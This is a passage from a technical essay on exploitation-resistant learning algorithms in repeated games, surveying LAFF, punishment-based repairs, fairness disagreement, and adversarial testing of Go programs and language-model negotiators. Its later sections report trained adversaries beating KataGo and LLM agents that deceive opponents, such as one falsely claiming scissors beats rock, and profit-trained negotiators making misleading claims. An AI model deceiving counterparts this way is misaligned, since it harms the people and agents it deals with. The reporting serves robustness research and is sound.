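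LAFF didn't always meet its benchmarks. In three games, its shortfall grew in proportion to the number of rounds against both Q-learning and a forgiving form of Tit-for-Tat, neither of which was exploiting it. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the switching tests were hard to tune because they depend on unknown quantities, and that the games may have been too short. They had tuned the tests on four other games. In another game, LAFF missed its security benchmark because it punished Manipulator for apparently trying to exploit it.

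A final experiment simulated a population whose members choose among the eight algorithms. An algorithm's share grew if it scored well against the current population, where its score was the worse of its average payoffs in the two roles. On average over 1,000 runs, LAFF took over the whole population. This is probably because LAFF earns almost as much from Q-learning as a Bully does (0.90 against 0.91 in the first role) but also does well against its own copies. Bullies do badly once they become common enough to meet each other.

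### Punishing every deviation

*Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (Bajaj, Das and colleagues, 2024) deters deviation more simply, by punishing any departure from the published algorithm. The incentive to deviate is measured by the rationality ratio, which is the highest payoff a player can get by deviating divided by its payoff from following the algorithm. An algorithm is c-rational if this ratio is at most c in every game.

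Fictitious play is not c-rational for any c. In the game used for the proof, two copies of the algorithm reach an outcome where the second player gets a payoff of 10. That player could get 10(c + 1) by committing to another action, because of how the first player would reply. Regret matching, a no-regret algorithm that favours the actions that would have most improved its past results, fails in the same way.

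Bajaj and colleagues repair both algorithms by adding a permanent punishment for deviating. The players first try every pair of actions in a fixed order to learn the payoffs. Each then runs the original algorithm and checks that the other is doing the same. Fictitious play is deterministic, so a player can predict the other's next move and spot a deviation at once. Regret matching randomises, so the repaired version compares action frequencies over increasingly long periods. A player that detects a deviation minimises the other's best possible payoff for the rest of the game. A player gains nothing by deviating if the punishment leaves it with no more than it would have received by following the algorithm.

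This can deter an opponent from doing something that would help both players. One of their test games has these payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 7, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 30 | 15, 15 | 8, 12 |

Left is Column's best action in a single round whatever Row does, and Row's best reply is Top, so the equilibrium gives Row 6 and Column 10. If Column commits to Middle, a Row player using regret matching learns to play Bottom. Column averaged 14.9 in the experiment, and the table implies that Row got nearly 15. The repaired algorithm punishes this commitment by playing Top forever. Column then has no reason to deviate because it can get at most 10, but Row misses out on 9 points per round.

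LAFF would accept the same offer, because Middle gives it 15, more than its egalitarian share of 13.4 in this game. If Column instead plays Left in just under five sixths of the rounds and Middle in the rest, Bottom is still Row's best reply, but Row gets only about 6.7 and Column about 27.5. LAFF would stop following that commitment because its payoff is below its egalitarian share. Unlike the repaired regret matching, LAFF has a fairness test that distinguishes a generous leader from a greedy one.

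The condition in Bajaj and colleagues' theorem can also fail in Chicken. Two copies of fictitious play that break ties in the same way always choose the same action. They yield together in about a third of the rounds and dare together in the rest, for an average payoff of 0.167. A player who deviates can get 0.25 by yielding to the punishment, so it does better being punished than following the algorithm.

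Both approaches depend on good information about the other player. Bajaj and colleagues show that if players can see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs, there are games in which no algorithm is c-rational for any c. A player that doesn't know its opponent's payoffs can't tell which action would punish that opponent.

### Partners with a different idea of fairness

LAFF's threshold assumes that the egalitarian solution is fair, but a partner may have good reasons to prefer another one. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this problem with an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together:

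| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total payoff, Stravinsky gives the worse-off player a higher payoff, and tossing a fair coin maximises the product of the two players' payoffs. Each outcome follows from a principle that treats the players impartially. Stastny and colleagues call a conflict between such principles normative disagreement.

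DiGiovanni and Tewari's version of the egalitarian solution measures gains from the security values, which are 4/3 for Row and 2/3 for Column. It selects Bach in two rounds out of nine, which gives Row an average of 2.44 and Column 1.78. Suppose LAFF plays as Column against a Row player that always chooses Bach to maximise the total payoff. Always choosing Bach too would earn LAFF 1, which is below its threshold, so it switches to the Egalitarian Leader and chooses Bach in only two of every nine rounds. Row's average falls from 4 to 0.89 and LAFF's from 1 to 0.22. Row also meets the formal definition of an exploiter, since it would earn 2.67 against Column's maxmin strategy.

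Stastny and colleagues found similar failures with LOLA and with amTFT, an algorithm that cooperates according to a chosen standard and punishes defection. They trained agents separately and then paired them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a related grid game, which have only one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In two games with several competing ways to cooperate, agents trained on the same standard did slightly worse with each other than with their training partners, and agents trained on different standards did much worse. In one of these games, amTFT punished some moves as defection even though they served another impartial standard.

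One reply is that the problem doesn't arise in every game. Chicken is symmetric, so a fair coin is an obvious compromise, and every impartial standard accepts it. (A player that cares only about the total would accept the Bully's outcome too, since the total is 1.25 either way.)

DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed threshold may prevent cooperation with partners who have other reasonable standards. A designer can lower V, which makes LAFF more flexible but also easier to exploit. They also suggest that LAFF needn't punish an opponent that does badly from its own demands, since such an opponent has no incentive to continue. Neither change resolves the concert example, because a Row player who wants the highest total profits from insisting on Bach, and a purely selfish Row player would behave the same way. Column can't tell them apart in this game, but could learn more by watching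 them in a game where the highest total favours Column.

A learner could also accept any outcome that some impartial standard recommends. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). No impartial standard recommends the second, so the learner can safely treat a demand for it as exploitation. But this rule may be too permissive unless it also requires that each player get at least what it can guarantee itself. In a game from *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, the outcome with the highest total payoff gives one player 0.1, although that player can guarantee itself 0.3.

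The egalitarian solution is also weak as a standard because it depends on the units in which the players measure their payoffs. Halving Column's payoffs in Chicken would not change Column's preferences, but under the egalitarian solution Column would then dare in two thirds of the rounds, and Row's fair value would fall from 0.625 to 0.5. A standard based on the product of the players' gains avoids this problem.

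Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can adapt to more than one standard. Their modified algorithm, amTFT(W), starts with one standard from a set W and draws again from W if the opponent appears to be following another. It punishes only behaviour that it still classifies as defection. In their experiments, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

This flexibility can be exploited too. An agent that accepts two standards ends up following whichever one a less flexible partner insists on. In the concert game, suppose each user can program an agent to accept both Bach and Stravinsky or to insist on its own favourite. If two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, the average payoffs, ignoring the time they take to agree, are:

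| | Column accepts both | Column insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Choosing a fairness standard becomes another game of Chicken, because each user wants to insist if the other is flexible and to be flexible if the other insists.

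## Testing an algorithm against opponents built to beat it

A designer who has added a security check or a fairness test still has to find out whether it works. The usual method is to pair the algorithm with every member of a fixed pool of opponents and average the results, as DiGiovanni and Tewari did with LAFF. Write A for the algorithm, π₁ to πₘ for the members of the pool, and V_L and V_O for the average payoffs of the learner and its opponent. The algorithm's score is then

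(1/m) · [ V_L(A, π₁) + … + V_L(A, πₘ) ]

An informed outsider chooses the plan π* that maximizes V_O(A, π*), which leaves the learner with V_L(A, π*). The score can be high even if this payoff is low, because π* may not be in the pool, and if it is, it has a weight of only 1/m.

Suppose a learner that plays best responses in Chicken meets nine opponents that alternate between daring and yielding, and one Bully. It earns 0.625 against each of the nine and 0.25 against the Bully, so its average score is 0.59, or 94% of its fair value. But an opponent who knows the learner's design will always play as the Bully does, so the learner's user gets 0.25.

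### The 2007 tests

Powers and colleagues called their testing unprecedented in the literature. They used GAMUT, a program that generates random games from 34 classes. Their pool for PCM(S) contained eight published learning algorithms, including Q-learning, a randomised form of fictitious play and several gradient learners. It also contained the maxmin strategy, random stationary strategies and random strategies that react to the previous outcome. In the main tests, each match lasted 200,000 rounds and only the last 20,000 counted.

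When every player ran the same algorithm, PCM(S) earned the most:

| Algorithm | Two players | Three players | Four players |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCM(S) | 0.496 | 0.675 | 0.559 |
| Q-learning | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.340 |
| WoLF-PHC | 0.389 | 0.449 | 0.292 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 0.374 | 0.411 | 0.255 |
| Maxmin strategy | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.023 |

Copies of PCM(S) recognise each other by their signal and then coordinate, which probably explains most of the lead. Self-play involves no outsiders, so these figures are not evidence about exploitation.

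The mixed matches include outsiders. Two copies of PCM(S) facing two copies of another algorithm earned the highest payoff, or close to it, in every game that Powers and colleagues show. Two copies facing a single outsider did even better by comparison. A lone copy facing two outsiders did worse. Powers and colleagues say this is because PCM(S) compromises more when there are more players it might cooperate with, and because if they don't cooperate, it has no partner and falls back on its maxmin strategy. An outsider who can enter several players in the same game may therefore weaken PCM(S) without any special plan.

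In the two-player tests, TPCM(A) did significantly better than PCM(A) against opponents outside their shared target class. The two algorithms differ mainly in TPCM(A)'s teaching phase and its choice of fallback, and many of the outsiders in the pool were ordinary learners that a patient teacher can lead. The result is good evidence that TPCM(A) can lead such learners, but it doesn't show how TPCM(A) would do against an outsider that tries to lead it. Godfather was in the pool but belongs to the target class, and Bully was not included. Powers and colleagues warn that a clever opponent such as Chang and Kaelbling's exploiter could take advantage of algorithms without payoff guarantees, but they did not build a similar exploiter for their own algorithms.

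Scoring only the last tenth of a match also hides some kinds of exploitation. Consider again the outsider in the Prisoner's Dilemma that defects during the 2,308 rounds of PCM(S)'s signal and then cooperates. Assuming that the two players cooperate as soon as the learner relabels the outsider, their average payoffs are:

| Rounds scored | Outsider | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| All of a 2,308-round match | 3.00 | 0.50 |
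| All of a 5,000-round match | 2.87 | 1.93 |
| All of a 200,000-round match | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| Last 20,000 of 200,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

PCM(S) also stayed ahead of GIGA-WoLF in the shorter matches that Powers and colleagues ran. But those scores again covered only the last tenth of each match, so they would not have included the opening losses shown in the second row of the table.

### The 2018 tournament

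In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across 144 types of two-player game in which each player has two actions. They ranked the algorithms on six measures in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. S++ did best, with a mean rank of 1.2. Manipulator, Powers and Shoham's 2005 algorithm, came second with 3.7, and Bully third with 4.8.

One of the six measures was a worst-case score, the lowest relative score that the algorithm obtained. These are some of the ranks for games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds:

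| Algorithm | Rank by average payoff | Rank by worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Manipulator | 3, 2, 3 | 5, 2, 4 |
| Bully | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 13, 20 |
| Fictitious play | 2, 8, 14 | 2, 8, 16 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 14, 19, 23 | 14, 15, 21 |
| Exp3 | 19, 23, 11 | 16, 23, 6 |

An algorithm's worst score against a pool of opponents can be far above its worst score against all possible opponents. Fictitious play has the second-best worst-case score in short games, ahead of the no-regret learners GIGA-WoLF and Exp3. Yet in zero-sum games, a planner such as Munoz de Cote and Jennings's can take far more from fictitious play than from a no-regret learner. Fictitious play could rank so high because the pool contained no such planner. The no-regret learners did earn little against the pool, but earning little is a different weakness from being easy to exploit.

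An algorithm's rank can depend heavily on the measure. In games of 50,000 rounds, Bully had the highest average payoff of all 25 algorithms but ranked 20th by worst-case score.

Another measure better approximates an informed outsider. For each algorithm, Crandall and colleagues calculated the share of partners against which it earned more than any other algorithm did. A user who knew the partner's algorithm would choose the top earner against it, though only from the 25 algorithms in the tournament. Bully ranked first on this measure in the longest games. In Chicken, S++ learned to give way to Bully.

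A follow-up study paired S++ with people, a kind of partner that wasn't in the pool, in four games of at least 50 rounds. S++ cooperated with copies of itself, but it and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. People also often failed to cooperate with each other, so S++ may not have been the cause. Still, its first place in the tournament did not predict how it would do with people.

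### A better procedure

Instead of adding more members to the pool, a designer can search for the opponent that does best against the algorithm:

1. Fix the algorithm's code and settings. If it learns during a match, let it keep learning exactly as it would in use.
2. Search for the opponent's best plan. In small games, the designer may be able to compute it. Otherwise, train an exploiter by reinforcement learning, with the algorithm as its only opponent. Run the training several times, starting some runs from known plans such as Bully, extortion and any openings that an audit of the pseudocode has found.
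3. Record both players' payoffs for the whole match and for each stage of it.
4. Repeat the search with exploiters that know different amounts about the algorithm.
5. Repeat it with matches of different lengths, including some shorter than the experimentation period, and with exploiters that do and don't know when the match will end.
6. After each repair, train new exploiters and keep the old ones for checking that earlier weaknesses have not returned.

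The exploiter's payoff alone doesn't show whether the exposure harms or helps the learner, so the designer needs both.

A designer can estimate how much a learner loses because its opponent knows the design by training two exploiters with the same method. The first gets only the payoff table and past matches, while the second also gets the source code and unlimited practice. The difference between the learner's payoffs against the two estimates the loss. Neither exploiter should have access to the learner's future random draws, because no real opponent could know them.

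Finding a profitable plan proves that the weakness exists. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there is no weakness, because the best plan can be hard to compute and training can get stuck. A designer should report how much computation the search used and how many runs failed.

The last step matters because a repair can be incomplete, and even a proof can contain an error, as Chakraborty and Stone found with CMLeS.

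### Trained adversaries in Go

Researchers have followed most of this procedure with programs that play Go. These programs are fixed policies trained by self-play. They don't learn about their opponent during a match, and they have no target class or security guarantee, so the results apply to learning algorithms in repeated games only by analogy.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a leading Go program, running at superhuman settings. An adversary trains by playing a frozen copy of KataGo. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict the replies, so its designers need to be able to query KataGo but not to see its weights.

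The adversaries do not play Go well in general. Their main attack leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and KataGo misjudges whether the ring is in danger of capture. Wang and colleagues found that the attack also works against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and that human experts can carry it out without a computer's help. KataGo had beaten nearly every ordinary opponent, but it learned mainly by playing itself, and those games had not exposed this mistake.

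Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, always with adversaries trained against the defended program. For the first defence, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that occur in the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training the program to beat it, for nine rounds. In each round the program played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Both defended programs were still easy to beat:

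| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute relative to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | Retrained original adversary | 92% | 8% |
| Training on attack positions | Adversary with a new strategy | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Final adversary in the series | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained adversary | 81% | Less than 5% |

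These rates depend on how many positions the program searches before each move, and searching more usually helps the program. But the final adversary in the series still won 42% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move, about a thousand times as many as Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program also lost to ring attacks, so the network's design is less likely to be the cause of the weakness. They suspect self-play training instead, because an opponent with the same habits gives the program little reason to explore.

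Testing a repaired program only against old adversaries is a poor test of the repair. After nine rounds of training against adversaries, the program lost only a low single-digit percentage of its games to them, but a new adversary could beat it most of the time. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. People can see that these are the same trick, but the defended programs had to learn each one separately.

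A failed attack can also be misleading. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did poorly against the newly defended program, and a designer who stopped there could have concluded that the repairs had worked. The final adversary beat all three of those programs, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

Tseng and colleagues use the computation needed to train a successful attacker as one measure of robustness. This measure would also suit repeated games. From it, a user of PCM(A) or LAFF would learn how much computation an opponent needs to find a profitable plan, though it doesn't replace a proof.

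### Tests on language-model agents

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test how well language models resist exploitation when they negotiate or play repeated games through text. The opponents differ in how much they know and in whether anyone has optimised them.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) varied only what the opponent knew. A buyer and a seller, both played by the same model, had up to six rounds to agree on the price of a cheap household item such as a bag of rice. Each had a reservation price, the worst price it could accept. The researchers told one, both or neither of them the other's reservation price and ran 80 negotiations per condition with each of five models.

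Economic theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of the gains from trade, but the opposite happened in all five models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides and only the seller was informed, the seller got 29% of the gains and the buyer 70%. When only the buyer was informed, the buyer got 32%. The informed agents often made misleading claims, but they still conceded towards the uninformed side's high or low opening offers. The informed agents knew their opponent's preferences, not its design, but the result suggests that an untrained opponent given a description of an algorithm may also fail to use the information, which would make the algorithm look safer than it is.

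Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents by rewarding them for their own profit, which made them better at bargaining but less honest. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the seller gained more than the buyer, and their total gains fell below those of the untrained agents.

Prompting an opponent to be difficult is also a weak substitute for training one to exploit the algorithm. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer with 30 billion parameters faced a seller prompted to sound desperate and beg for a quick deal. The buyer earned an average reward of 0.695, compared with 0.380 for GPT-5.4, although it completed fewer of its negotiations (77% versus 89%). The buyer evidently doesn't give in to begging, but a seller trained to exploit it might find a more effective tactic.

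*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained an opponent against a fixed agent. In its game, Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each round, both players receive a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange messages and then claim coins. If their claims total more than ten, each gets a share proportional to their claim. Each player averages 50 per round if the player who values the coins more always takes them all, and 27.5 if both always claim everything.

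The researchers froze GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, and trained the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B against it. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to exploit the larger model, and the gap between their payoffs then widened. For example, Qwen claimed that scissors beats rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The results are averaged over three training runs, and a single run against GPT-5 nano showed a similar pattern. Both frozen models used low reasoning effort and might resist exploitation better with more.

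Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen agents with Advantage Alignment, a method for shaping opponents that teaches an agent to favour moves that help its partner after the partner has treated it well, and to avoid them after it has been treated badly. Tests against agents trained only for their own reward gave these average payoffs:

| Agent | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
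|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximise the joint reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The first row shows why a test should report both payoffs. The greedy agent earned only 0.7 more than two joint-reward agents earn with each other, but its partner lost 32.4. In the second row, the greedy agent earned much less than it would have by cooperating. When Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new opponents against them, those opponents learned to cooperate.

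This is encouraging but limited. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment training runs ended in greedy play, and the method failed when the researchers tried it on a different model without adjusting its settings. They tested robustness only by experiment, without proving a worst-case guarantee, and the Go programs had also seemed secure until someone trained a different attacker.

The target was frozen in those tests. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) studied a target that was still learning, which is closer to the original objection. Both players started from Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The ordinary learner updated its strategy after every 20-round game. The other player, the shaper, updated only after five such games, to maximise its total reward over all of them, so it could learn how its play changed the learner. It saw the history of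 moves but not the learner's parameters or update rule.

After training, each pair played 100 games. The average payoffs per round were:

| Game | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and matching pennies, the learner earned far less than its security value. A working safety guarantee would have prevented this in a long enough game. In Chicken, the learner earned about what it gets by yielding to a player who dares, so a security check would probably not have helped. In Stag Hunt, which resembles the assurance game, the shaper tripled the learner's payoff by steering both players to the better equilibrium.

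Garcia Segura and colleagues also found that the shaper's advantage did not come from extra information alone. An ordinary learner given a summary of earlier moves, with its training unchanged, could not exploit its opponent. The shaper also succeeded against learners with three other starting strategies, earning between 3.95 and 3.99 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A final variation changed the shaper's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that the shaper earned the most from mutual cooperation, and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. The same training method then led both players to cooperate, and the learner averaged 2.86 per round, compared with 0.10 against the selfish shaper.
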